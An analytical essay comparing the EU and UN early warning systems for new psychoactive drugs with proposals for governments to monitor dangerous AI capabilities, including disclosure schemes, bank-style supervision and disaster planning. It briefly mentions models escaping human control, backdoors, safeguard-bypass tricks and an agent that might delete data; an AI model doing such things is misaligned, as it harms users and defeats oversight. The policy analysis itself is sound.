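# Drug early warning systems as a model for monitoring new AI capabilities

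## How a new drug is detected, assessed and put under control

A drug early warning system is a permanent arrangement for collecting signs of a new drug, checking them and warning the people who can act. The European Union has run one since 1997, and the United Nations runs another. Police, customs officers, hospitals and laboratories supply the signs. Scientists then judge how dangerous the substance is, and a political body decides whether to make trafficking in it a crime by adding it to a legal list.

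Governments have a comparable problem with artificial intelligence (AI). Companies release AI models without fully knowing what they can do, and some of the models' abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, could do serious harm. The drug system offers a possible pattern for finding such abilities early and deciding what to do about them. The fit is imperfect because police cannot seize an ability as they can a powder, and because AI models come from known companies rather than a street market. Judging how much these differences matter requires some detailed knowledge of how the drug system works.

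### What counts as a new drug

Two UN treaties, the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs and the 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, form the basis of international drug control. Each names the substances it controls in lists called schedules. A chemist who slightly alters a listed molecule may produce a drug that has much the same effects but is not on any list. The legal term for such a drug is a new psychoactive substance. The EU's *Council Framework Decision 2004/757/JHA* (2004), as amended, defines it as a substance not covered by either convention that "may pose health or social risks similar to those posed by" the substances they cover.

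A drug can count as "new" years after it was invented. The European Monitoring Centre for Drugs and Drug Addiction (EMCDDA) noted in its operating guidelines for the early warning system that chemists had described many of these drugs in papers and patents years before anyone sold them. (The EMCDDA became the European Union Drugs Agency, or EUDA, in July 2024.) The word "may" in the definition lets officials monitor a substance before anyone has shown that it harms people.

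The system grew out of the unexpected arrival of MDMA (ecstasy) and similar drugs in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Governments worried about health, and also that if one country banned a drug and its neighbour did not, their police and courts could not easily work together against the people selling it. In 1997 they agreed on information exchange, risk assessment and control measures, and every later revision of the law has kept those three steps.

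### From a gram of powder to a formal notification

On 14 August 2024 Swedish police seized 0.96 grams of white-beige powder. Chemists identified it as cychlorphine, a synthetic opioid, using gas chromatography–mass spectrometry, which separates a mixture and weighs the fragments of each molecule, and nuclear magnetic resonance, which shows how the atoms connect. The EUDA (2026) recounts the case in its initial report on the drug. The first sign of a new drug can also come from a poisoned patient's blood or from a sample that a user gives to a drug checking service.

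New drugs can be hard to identify. The stimulant 2-MMC, for example, has the same atoms and the same mass as 3-MMC and 4-MMC, and differs only in the position of one small group of atoms. An instrument that relies on mass alone cannot tell the three apart. A laboratory needs a further method or a reference standard, which is a pure sample of the known compound to compare with the unknown one. Many European laboratories can make the distinction, but not all, so the EUDA's initial report on 2-MMC (2025) left out every detection that did not specify the variant. Sellers had also passed off roughly 1,500 of the 1,900 or so samples from drug checking services as something else, mostly 3-MMC. Still, any properly equipped laboratory can determine whether a sample is 2-MMC.

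The laboratory's finding goes to the national focal point, the authority that supplies a country's drug information to the EUDA. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1322* (2023) of the European Parliament and Council, the agency's current founding law, requires each member state to ensure that its focal point and its unit at Europol, the EU police agency, pass on their information "without undue delay", but sets no limit in days. The EUDA then sends a formal notification to the whole network.

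The notification for cychlorphine came on 24 February 2025, more than six months after the seizure. The delay matters because the notification allows laboratories elsewhere to add the substance to their routine screening. Until then, a toxicologist in another country may miss the drug in a blood sample. Austrian and French cases that came to light later suggest that cychlorphine was already on the European market in June 2024.

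Most substances stay under routine monitoring, but the EUDA placed cychlorphine under intensive monitoring 18 days after the notification. This requires member states to speed up their reports of any event involving the drug. Seizures of the drug rose from 18 in 2024 to 142 in 2025, with 68 more in the first three months of 2026. In Latvia, chemists found it in 10 of 181 used syringes from late 2024 and in 111 of 200 from late 2025. By the end of March 2026, four member states had confirmed 31 deaths of people exposed to it, all but one since August 2025. However, cychlorphine was the only drug present in just four of those deaths. Investigators judged that it caused or contributed to 17, and nobody reported its role in the other 14.

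### The initial report and the risk assessment

The next stage begins when the EUDA, the European Commission (the EU's executive) or a majority of member states considers that a substance might pose health or social risks at EU level. The EUDA uses five criteria: reports of health problems; reports of social problems; reports of the drug being seized; the drug's pharmacology and similarity to better-studied substances; and its potential to spread. On 13 April 2026, the EUDA found that cychlorphine met every criterion except the one on social problems.

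That finding obliges the agency to write an initial report, and from this point the law sets deadlines. National focal points have two weeks to answer a request for more information. The EUDA must ask the European Medicines Agency whether the substance is in any medicine, ask Europol about criminal groups, and ask the EU agencies for chemicals, disease control and food safety for any information they have. It must deliver the report within five weeks of those requests, or six if the report covers several chemically similar substances.

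The Commission then has two weeks in which it may request a full risk assessment. The threshold for this has risen, and the initial report must now contain indications that the substance might pose *severe* public health risks. The EUDA's Scientific Committee carries out the assessment and the agency delivers it within six weeks, though the Commission can grant more time for research. The committee considers the drug's toxicity, its potential for dependence, its effect on public order, how widely people use it, how far it could spread, and whether it has legitimate uses. Under the EMCDDA's risk assessment guidelines, the committee takes a weight-of-evidence approach, combining sources of unequal quality and giving each as much weight as it deserves.

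Under the 2023 regulation, the committee does not assess a drug that is an active substance in a medicine that is authorised, awaiting authorisation or in clinical trials. It also does not normally assess a drug if the World Health Organization (WHO) has nearly finished assessing it or the UN has decided against controlling it, unless there is enough evidence to suggest that the EU needs its own assessment.

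The evidence can be thin even at this stage. When the Commission listed 2-MMC and two other stimulants, one of them, 4-BMC, had not been linked to any deaths or confirmed poisonings. The Commission listed it on the basis of three suspected poisonings, about a tonne of seized powder and a close chemical resemblance to drugs already under control. In *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2025/2062* (2025), the Commission acknowledged that further research could answer many of the open questions about all three stimulants.

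### The decision

The Commission lists a substance by adopting a delegated act, a measure it takes under a power given to it by the European Parliament and the Council (the member states' ministers). The act adds the substance by name to the annex of the framework decision, which brings it within the EU's definition of a "drug". Before adopting the act, the Commission must consider whether use of the substance and its potential to spread are significant, whether the harm to health is life-threatening and whether the social harm is severe.

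At this stage the Commission has no fixed deadline but must act "without undue delay". If it concludes within six weeks of receiving the risk assessment that a ban is unnecessary, it must explain why to Parliament and the Council. Once it adopts an act, either body can block it within two months, and either can extend that period by two more. Member states then have six months from the act's entry into force to apply criminal penalties, though *Directive (EU) 2017/2103* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2017) urges them to do so sooner where possible. Any country may also ban the substance on its own at any time, and several do so in advance through generic laws that cover whole chemical families.

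The dates of the two cases show which steps take the most time. The dates for the end of the 2-MMC case come from the Commission's directive and the EUDA's *EU takes action to control three harmful new drugs*.

| Step | 2-MMC | Cychlorphine |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure behind the notification | 14 March 2014 | 14 August 2024 |
| Formal notification | 8 May 2014 | 24 February 2025 |
| Intensive monitoring | 10 July 2024 | 14 March 2025 |
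| Start of data collection for the initial report | 28 February 2025 | 15 April 2026 |
| Delivery of the risk assessment | 27 May 2025 | second half of 2026 |
| Commission's decision | 14 October 2025 | announced 7 December 2026 |
| Entry into force | 12 January 2026 | pending |
| Deadline for national law | 12 July 2026 | six months after entry into force |

For 2-MMC, the steps with statutory deadlines took only 88 days, from the start of data collection to the finished risk assessment. The Commission then took 20 weeks to adopt its act. It was a little faster with 3-MMC. According to the EMCDDA's risk assessment report on 3-MMC, the Scientific Committee assessed the drug on 18 November 2021 and the Commission decided to list it about 17 weeks later, on 18 March 2022.

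The gap of almost eleven years between notification and initial report is less damning than it looks. China, where the early supply came from, banned 2-MMC in October 2015, and the drug nearly vanished. Between 2018 and 2021, European authorities reported nine cases of powder, weighing 39 grams in all. An EU ban in 2016 would therefore have outlawed something hardly anyone was selling. The drug came back in 2022, after the Netherlands had banned 3-MMC and importers had found suppliers in India, and more than 33 tonnes arrived in 2024 alone. By 2025, 21 member states already controlled 2-MMC under their own laws, so the EU listing mainly added a common rule for cross-border policing.

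Cychlorphine is the harder case for the system, because the harm came fast. The European Commission's *Commission decides to ban two harmful new synthetic opioids* (2026) announced the decision to ban cychlorphine and a related drug, spirochlorphine, nearly 28 months after the Swedish seizure. Trafficking offences will carry maximum sentences of at least one to three years, and at least five to ten in serious cases, according to The Brussels Times's *EU bans synthetic opioids tied to 30 deaths over two years* (2026). If the act moves at the pace of the 2025 one, national laws will be due around September 2027. The ban may also lead producers to switch to new drugs. The EUDA thinks cychlorphine itself spread partly because China had banned an earlier family of opioids, the nitazenes, in July 2025. The agency's *European Drug Report 2026* (2026) called this practice of replacing banned drugs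 a "reactive replacement strategy".

### Why different bodies do the work

One agency could in principle do all of this. The EU divides the job, and there are decent reasons for it.

Detection has to be spread widely because evidence of a new drug can turn up wherever an officer opens a parcel or a doctor treats an overdose. The EUDA, in Lisbon, has no laboratory and relies on a network of national ones. Assessment is a scientific question, and a committee of scientists can judge how toxic a drug is without deciding whether prison is a sensible response to it. The decision to control a drug creates criminal offences across the EU, except in Denmark, which has an opt-out, so it belongs with a body that elected politicians can overrule.

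The division also allows the standard of proof to rise from one step to the next. A focal point can report a substance because it *may* be harmful, but the Commission can list it only after deciding that the risks are severe. If every report led automatically to a ban, careful officials would hesitate to report anything, and the system would lose the weak early signals it exists to collect.

The separation is far from complete, though. The Scientific Committee is part of the EUDA, so the agency that warns about a new drug also organises its assessment. The Commission is involved throughout, since it can request an initial report, chooses whether to request a risk assessment, and decides whether to control the drug. If it did not want a ban, it could end a case after the initial report by not requesting a risk assessment.

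### The same steps at the United Nations

The UN system follows the same order with different institutions. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime runs the Early Warning Advisory, which collects reports of new substances from governments and laboratories and had logged 1,230 substances by November 2023. Each year, the WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence reviews a small selection and recommends whether to control them. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, made up of 53 states, then votes. Listing a drug under the 1971 convention requires two-thirds of the Commission's members, while listing it under the 1961 convention requires only a majority of those voting. The 1971 convention is unusually explicit about who decides what. It makes the WHO's findings "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", but lets the states also consider economic, social, legal and administrative factors. Once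 a drug is listed under a treaty, the parties to that treaty must control it domestically. Countries can also control a drug before the Commission votes, and US law permits temporary control before the full scientific review.

### How many substances get through

About one new substance a week appears in Europe. The EUDA (2026), in the news release for its annual drug report, counted 50 first reports in 2025, which brought the number of monitored substances to 1,050. First reports ran at around 50 a year from 2016 to 2022, then fell to 26 in 2023, according to the EUDA's *New psychoactive substances* (2024). Not all monitored substances are in circulation at once, and laboratories detect about 400 of those already on file in a typical year.

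Very few new drugs reach a risk assessment. Under the first version of the system, from 1997 to 2005, member states notified just over 30 drugs, scientists assessed nine, and six came under control throughout the EU. Then the internet and cheap chemical manufacturing multiplied the number of new substances, and assessment did not keep pace. The report on 3-MMC, from late 2021, is number 34 in the EMCDDA's series of risk assessments. The handful since then bring the total to about forty, or roughly one in every 26 substances under monitoring.

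The system usually produces information about a drug rather than a ban. This isn't necessarily a failure, because many new drugs sell badly and disappear, and national bans or UN control cover others.

### What any early warning system needs

A notification is useful only if someone can act on it. A health service can stock up on naloxone, the antidote to opioid overdose, and charities can warn the people most likely to take the drug. The EUDA also runs a separate European Drug Alert System for urgent dangers. *From environmental disasters to emerging drugs* (Freestone, Siefried and colleagues, 2025) adapts the theory of warning systems for environmental disasters into a framework for understanding, mapping and assessing drug warning systems.

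Disaster planners usually divide a warning system into four parts: understanding the hazard and who is exposed to it, monitoring and forecasting it, communicating the warning, and being able to respond. A failure in any one part can make the other three useless. An accurate cyclone forecast doesn't help a village that has no radio to receive it or no shelter to use.

Measured against that scheme, the European drug system does a good deal of monitoring and has a well-organised channel for communication, but it is weak at forecasting. A meteorologist can see a storm while it is still at sea, but the first sign of a new drug is usually a packet that somebody has already bought or sold. The earliest confirmed death involving cychlorphine was in August 2024, the same month as the Swedish seizure.

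### The AI terms

An early warning system for AI would monitor models. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical parameters, which its developer sets by training it on large amounts of data. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so it can lose that status within months. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall the copies.

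A capability is something a model can do with suitable prompts, tools and computing power, whether or not anyone has seen it do so. In a capability evaluation, testers give the model a task, such as finding a security flaw in a piece of software, and record how often it succeeds. Success shows that the model has the capability, but failure may only mean that the testers did not find the right prompt or supply the right tools.

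## Proposals for an AI early warning system and the systems they copy

Proposals to give governments early warning of new AI capabilities go back at least to 2021, when Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that governments should measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society, partly to spot threats quickly. In 2023 Toby Shevlane and colleagues argued for evaluations of dangerous capabilities in particular. These evaluations can give early warning because a developer may discover that a model could help with a cyberattack before anyone has used it for one. Later proposals mostly assume that such evaluations exist and deal with what should happen to the results.

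### Software flaws

After interviewing 66 experts, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues wrote a detailed proposal for the United States, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024). They based it loosely on how the software industry handles security flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the program's maker, often through a neutral coordinator, and doesn't publicize it until the maker has had time to fix it. O'Brien and colleagues wanted a similar process for "dual-use" AI capabilities, which could seriously threaten security or public health but may also help people defend themselves.

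Anyone who tests models could report such a capability, including the developer's staff, a contractor, an independent researcher or a government evaluator. The report would go to a coordinator, ideally a government office, which would sort the reports and pass the important ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to act on them. Each kind of danger would have a working group under a lead agency, such as the Department of Energy for nuclear weapons. A threat to hundreds or thousands of lives would go to the President and the National Security Council. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024), in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, estimated that the office would cost $8 million a year and need 15 staff to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies.

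O'Brien and colleagues give a hypothetical example. Partway through training, a developer discovers that its model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. CISA verifies the result and informs the National Security Council, while the developer tightens security around the model. Government agencies then use the model to find and patch the flaws. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, but achieves very little.

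Something like the first half of this story has since happened, but with no coordinator, so a private company chose which defenders to warn. Anthropic's model Mythos could find and exploit hidden flaws in the software behind banks, power grids and governments. According to Michael Posner's *It's Time to Regulate Frontier AI the Way We Regulate Drugs*, the company delayed the public release, shared the model with more than 40 organisations and urged them to develop fixes.

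The plan depends on a head start. O'Brien and colleagues say it can succeed only if hostile actors either don't know that the capability exists or can't get a model that has it. Software makers can use a head start well because they can issue a patch. *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's survey of analogies for AI, warns that this may not work for AI, since the weaknesses that an AI capability exploits may lie in society and be much harder to patch. For example, no update would protect everyone's immune system from a new pathogen. O'Brien and colleagues partly allow for this, because they would use the extra time to stop a capability from spreading if no defence is possible.

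Getting the reports may be harder, because companies worry about leaked trade secrets and damaged reputations. Testers may also risk prosecution, since proving that a model has correctly designed an illegal drug could mean making the drug. The people who receive the reports would need to agree on what counts as serious. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a scale of responses from "Track" to "Act", like the one CISA uses for software flaws. But they point out that one official might take a "high" danger to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand.

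### Bank supervision

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) bases its proposal on the rules that governments wrote for banks after the 2008 financial crisis. "Macro-prudential" supervisors look for risks building up across the whole financial system, which they can miss by checking banks one at a time. Basel III, a set of international standards, for example, requires banks with riskier assets to hold more capital. Mehta wants something similar for models that AI companies use internally, because the most capable versions usually appear inside companies first and few rules apply to them there.

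The proposal has two layers. The reporting layer has the same finders, coordinator and defenders as the 2024 proposal, but finders would report more than dangerous capabilities. They would also report signs that a model is escaping human control, security breaches such as the theft of a model, and hidden faults such as backdoors. The coordinator would compare reports from different companies. If the same trick for getting round safeguards worked on two companies' models in one reporting period, the coordinator would treat this as a warning about the whole industry, which neither company could have seen alone.

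The second layer consists of three indicators that determine how strict a company's safeguards must be. "Effective compute-at-risk" estimates how much damage a model could do if it went wrong:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used to train the model, A is its autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning how many systems and users it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 matches the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. A very capable model in a sealed environment would score near zero because it has almost no reach, but somebody might soon connect it to other systems. Mehta therefore sets a minimum value of R for highly capable models and has the coordinator recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changes.

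"Cumulative red-team hours" measures how thoroughly experts have tried to make the model misbehave. It multiplies each tester's hours by one weight for independence and another for access. Under Mehta's illustrative weights, 100 hours of work by a fully independent tester count as 100 if the tester can examine the model's internals, but as 20 if the tester can use only the ordinary interface. The "alignment robustness score" runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model follows its safety rules under hostile prompts and during long tasks.

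Worse readings on the indicators would bring stricter controls, such as isolation from networks, slower deployment and independent audits. Controls would also tighten across the industry when capabilities advanced unusually fast, and relax when progress slowed. If a model crossed a preset danger threshold, controls could tighten immediately.

Nobody has tried any of this yet. Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot and notes that the two US agencies meant to run it, the Bureau of Industry and Security and CAISI, the government's AI testing body, have no power to demand incident reports. Companies would also have an incentive to make their numbers look better, as banks do. Under the Basel banking rules, a bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. Mehta suggests standard scoring tables for the same purpose.

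Mehta acknowledges deeper problems. An auditor can check a bank's balance sheet, but no accounting rule establishes what a model can do. AI capabilities change over weeks or quarters, whereas credit cycles take years, and there is no central bank to step in if the safeguards fail. He accepts that the indicators could give false assurance. I find the cross-company reporting easier to defend than the formulas, since it would be useful even if nobody could agree on a value for A.

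### Disasters and accidents

In February 2025, China's National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside natural disasters and infectious diseases. In April, President Xi Jinping called on the country to "establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

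China's general law on emergencies divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, watching for early signs, response, and rebuilding. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend that companies monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time. Chinese rules also require companies to register many public-facing models with regulators and pass a security assessment before release.

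These measures mostly target harmful content and ordinary security failures. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to add tests for catastrophic risks. Each developer would have to state in advance which capabilities it will test for, what result would count as dangerous, and what it will do if a model produces that result. The tests would serve as the monitoring phase and the promised safeguards as the preparedness phase.

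China has already restricted the use of one AI product in response to a warning. In early 2026, many Chinese companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misinterpret instructions and delete emails or important production data, and central regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. Drug warnings sometimes lead to restrictions too, but these regulators were responding to a particular product and had no standing list to add it to.

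Other proposals are modeled on accident reporting in medicine and aviation. Hospitals, drug companies and airlines report side effects, equipment faults and near misses so that regulators can notice patterns. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend that AI developers and users do the same after a model's release. Regulators could often respond with powers they already have. *Beyond Training* (2026) also draws on drug monitoring, aviation safety reporting and the monitoring of bank transactions. It argues that if AI were monitored as drugs are, regulators would watch the system as people really use it, and could collect reports themselves instead of relying on a company that might want to hide something.

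*Signals in the Noise* (2026) calls for an international body, funded independently of industry, to watch what highly capable AI agents are doing in the real world. It recommends "monitoring, not regulation", with no rules attached to the warnings. The body would resemble the first of the drug system's three stages, without the other two.

### Nobody has proposed copying the drug system

None of these proposals names the drug early warning system as its model, and no other published AI proposal appears to do so. The Institute for Law & AI's survey lists 55 analogies for AI, including brains, nuclear weapons and electricity. The closest to a drug is steroids, a comparison for AI that boosts a worker's output. The survey by itself is weak evidence that no such proposal exists, because it mostly covers analogies for the technology rather than for the institutions that might govern it.

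People who call for AI to be regulated like drugs usually mean medicines. A medicines regulator decides whether a known company may sell a product that the company has submitted for approval, while the drug early warning system deals with products that nobody has submitted for approval.

The closest borrowing from the law on illegal drugs is in a paper on online deception, *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024). It compares two ways US law controls drugs: listing chemicals by name and, under a provision Congress added in 1986, covering any chemical "substantially similar" in structure and effect to certain listed drugs. The paper uses this comparison to consider how specific a ban on deceptive techniques should be. It does not discuss early warning systems.

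The comparison between drug warnings and AI warnings is therefore an analysis of the design they share. No movement or advocates promote it, and it has to be judged on its merits.

### The argument from analogy

The argument has four premises:

1. New hazards keep appearing in both fields.
2. The law in both fields lags behind them.
3. The evidence about them is scattered among many people.
4. Both fields need a legal list that officials can update.

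If all four premises are true, a system that meets these needs for drugs might also meet them for AI. But any of the premises could be false.

The arrival of new drug hazards is easy to document. EUDA's *The EU Early Warning System monitors 1000 NPS* reports 47 new substances in 2024. AI capabilities can also appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed for a while. But several of the experts whom O'Brien and colleagues consulted worried about capabilities that grow in small steps, none of them alarming enough to report. If most dangerous capabilities grow like that, regular measurement of the kind Mehta proposes would suit AI better than notifications, because there would be few distinct events to report.

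The claim that law lags behind is only partly true of AI. Drug law falls behind because chemists can make new substances that it doesn't name. But using a model to break into a bank's computers is a crime under laws that never mention AI. Legislatures can also write definitions that change as models improve. The Center for Data Innovation points out that the EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. The claim holds best for dangers that arise before anyone commits a crime, such as a company's decision to release a model that would make an attack much easier.

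Evidence about new AI capabilities may be less scattered than evidence about new drugs. Thousands of police officers, doctors and chemists might come across a new drug, whereas O'Brien and colleagues expected the most significant new AI capabilities to come from five to ten companies. If those companies know nearly everything worth knowing, a government could order them to report it and would have little need for a network. Before a model's release, evidence is often withheld rather than scattered. A network like Europe's would add most after release, when evidence spreads out as outside researchers and criminals try things that the developer never tested, especially if the model is open-weight.

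AI law already has something like an updatable list. The European Commission can change the thresholds that bring a model under the AI Act's stricter rules by delegated act, the same kind of act it uses to ban a drug. Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to plan for changing their thresholds, and even what those thresholds measure. There would be no reason to make a list if a general duty to keep models safe worked just as well, or if nobody could describe a capability precisely enough to list it. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague.

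There is also an unstated fifth premise, that the drug system is worth copying. Lawrence and Pozen (2026), in *Drug Scheduling as Institutional Design*, argue that US drug control law has fuelled mass incarceration, kept people from drugs they need and enabled an opioid crisis. If they are right, a legal list can do great harm even when officials have good information. They criticise how the US lists drugs, not the early detection of new ones. An AI list also need not carry prison sentences; it could require a company to run more tests or secure its model better. Still, their criticism applies to listing, the step that most distinguishes the drug model from its rivals.

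### What the drug model adds and what it lacks

| Model | Who reports | What they report | Who receives it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs in the EU | Police, hospitals and laboratories, through national focal points | A newly identified substance | The EU drugs agency | A warning, and sometimes a risk assessment and a ban |
| Software flaws (O'Brien and colleagues) | Anyone who tests a model | A dangerous capability | A government coordinator | Defenders prepare before the public finds out |
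| Bank supervision (Mehta) | Companies, testers and researchers | Capabilities, breaches and three indicators | A government coordinator | Controls tighten as the indicators worsen |
| Disaster response (Zhang and colleagues) | Developers | Test results and incidents | Regulators | Planned safeguards, then emergency measures |
| Medical and aviation accidents (Bommasani and colleagues) | Developers and users | Harm after release | Government | Regulators use existing powers |

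Above all, the drug model has a fixed legal route from a first sighting to a binding decision. In 2017, for instance, acryloylfentanyl became the first fentanyl derivative to go through a risk assessment and come under EU control, according to EUDA's *Interactive timeline. 25 years of the EU Early Warning System*. The proposal from O'Brien and colleagues has no equivalent. Defenders may ask for new laws or stronger security, but nobody is obliged to decide whether a capability should carry legal duties. Kraprayoon and colleagues present this as an advantage, since their plan places no restrictions on how companies do business. This probably makes companies more willing to talk, but it also means that an accurate, prompt and well-circulated report could lead to no change in the AI model.

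Mehta's proposal comes closer, because its indicators lead directly to controls. But it relies on a numerical threshold for much of what the EU assigns to scientists and then to a political body. Automatic controls are faster, but they are only as good as the number that triggers them, and a company has more to gain from manipulating a formula than from arguing with a committee that can look at other evidence.

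The other models also have strengths. A software coordinator can keep a report confidential while defenders prepare, which matters when attackers would learn from the news what to try, but a European drug notification has to reach laboratories everywhere. Bank supervisors can adjust their demands gradually, which the EU can't do when it decides whether to list a drug. Disaster planners rehearse, and Zhang and colleagues recommend regular exercises based on past emergencies and near misses, along with reviews that look for the causes of a failure rather than someone to blame.

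The systems differ most in how they treat the producer. Software makers, banks, airlines and drug companies are lawful businesses that regulators can identify and often need to work with, whereas the sellers of a new street drug are usually unknown and unwilling to help. Most frontier AI companies resemble the banks, and their models have many legitimate uses, so a system based on seizure and prohibition would forgo cooperation that a government could get from them. The drug warning system fits better once someone has stripped the safeguards from an open-weight model and shared copies, because no company can then recall them and the first sign of trouble may come from a police investigation.

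## What counts as one new AI capability

The European drug system can count its hazards because each one is a molecule whose structure doesn't depend on who examines it. When a Latvian and an Austrian laboratory both report cychlorphine, they mean the same molecule.

Laboratories also standardize how they test samples. *PS2MS*, an article on identifying new drugs, explains that mass spectrometers usually hit a sample with electrons at the same fixed energy, so a given molecule breaks into the same fragments on any manufacturer's machine.

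New drugs can spread before laboratories have reference standards for them, according to *Soft Independent Modeling of Class Analogies*, and the cheap portable instruments officers use at a seizure may recognise only broad chemical groups. These are practical problems in identifying a drug, which still has a definite chemical structure.

Suppose that British and American government testers each examine a new AI model, and both report that it can break into company networks. They need to know whether they have found the same thing, whether it is new, and whether a third institute that found nothing has contradicted them. To answer these questions, they need a way to identify what they have found, as chemical structure identifies a drug. They could use the model, the capability or the score on a test.

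### Naming the model

A model is a set of files, and ordinary software can compute a short code, or hash, from their contents. If two institutes get the same hash, they can be as sure that they have the same model as chemists can be that two samples contain the same drug.

Any change to a model's files, however trivial, changes the hash. Rounding off the parameters so that the model fits on a smaller computer produces a new hash, though the model behaves almost identically. Fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on new examples, also produces a new hash, but the model may now do things that the original did badly or refused to do. A new hash therefore doesn't show whether the model's capabilities have changed. The EU accepts a similar problem with drugs, and treats near-identical ones such as 2-MMC and 3-MMC as separate substances. If it did the same with models,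 it would have to issue notifications for thousands of variants of every popular open-weight model, nearly all of them of no interest.

A model's public name is not specific enough for a warning about a new capability. Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute two successive versions of Mythos Preview, and the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks from start to finish (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). A warning about "Mythos Preview" would have left other governments unsure which version it meant, and they could not have checked, because a closed model's files stay on the company's servers.

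Institutes should still record exactly which files they tested. That record identifies what carries the hazard, but a warning also has to describe the hazard.

### Naming the capability

Philosophers would call a capability a disposition, a property that shows only in certain circumstances. *Extended Intelligence* (2022) uses the standard example of a fragile glass, which breaks when struck but is fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. *Capabilities* (2024) adds that a capability depends on the thing that has it. A student who has learned to program in C++ can lose the ability only through a change in her brain, whereas an officer's authority to give orders depends on other people. By this reasoning, a company that uses a filter to block questions about hacking before they reach its model has removed a permission but left the model's capability unchanged.

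Defining a capability by what a model would do in given circumstances suits an early warning system, which is supposed to find out what a model could do before anyone has done it. But it is hard to decide which circumstances count. Almost anything will break if you hit it hard enough, and people call a glass fragile because a light knock is enough. Similarly, two models might both be able to find a flaw in a bank's software, one at the first request and the other after ten thousand failures and a month of expert help. *Extended Intelligence* accepts that an intelligent system must perform its tasks above some minimum level, but somebody has to choose that level. Chemists don't have to make a similar choice to decide whether a molecule is cychlorphine.

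It can also be unclear what has the capability. *Capabilities* gives the example of the Rafah border crossing, where the fences, gates and armed guards can stop people only together. AI models often depend on other software in the same way. When the organisation ARC Prize let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write and run code while playing puzzle games, the model built a maze solver for one game and small software libraries for others. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* credits the results of that run to the model and its tools combined. A warning that credited them to the model alone would mislead anyone who tested the model without the tools.

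Finally, a test that doesn't find a capability can't show that it is absent. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 1*, an article from a European think tank, gives the example of a model that never lies in a hundred tests but might still lie in other circumstances. Testers also don't know how many capabilities remain to be found, so AI monitoring can't have an equivalent of the EUDA's count of 1,050 monitored substances.

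### Naming the score

Two institutes can compare test scores, but a model can get different scores on the same test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored both 100% and 70.3% on one test in November 2026.

The test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends partly on how many moves it needs compared with human players. The two results came from different harnesses, the software around a model that gives it tools, passes it information and controls what it remembers. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and summarises the conversation when it gets too long.

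Other models show similar gaps:

| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The last figure for Claude comes from ARC Prize's results table, which gives one score per model without stating the harness. It was probably the adapted one. If so, the ranking depends on the harness, because Claude beats GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard harness but loses to it on the adapted one.

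GPT-6 Astra's score depends not only on the harness but also on how much the model reasons before it acts, which users can choose. On the standard harness it scored 62.7% at the maximum setting, 17.5% at the low setting and, oddly, 35.2% with reasoning switched off. A tester who chose the standard harness and the low setting would therefore have reported 17.5% for a model that could score 99.9%. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 against $38,000.

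Comparing scores from different test setups can make progress look faster than it is. ARC Prize's results table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July 2026 and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, but only the July score came from the standard harness. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on that harness. Going from 7.78% to 62.7% in two months is still a huge advance, and an official would be right to ask about it, but it is smaller than the one the table seems to show.

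OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company's staff had looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, was so bad at puzzle games. They found that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves as the record grew. Changing two settings raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses both settings in its ordinary products, so the test had understated what the model could already do for paying customers.

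ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that a standard approach without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair. A common harness is better for comparing models, but the higher score matters more for a warning about danger, since criminals will use whatever settings work best.

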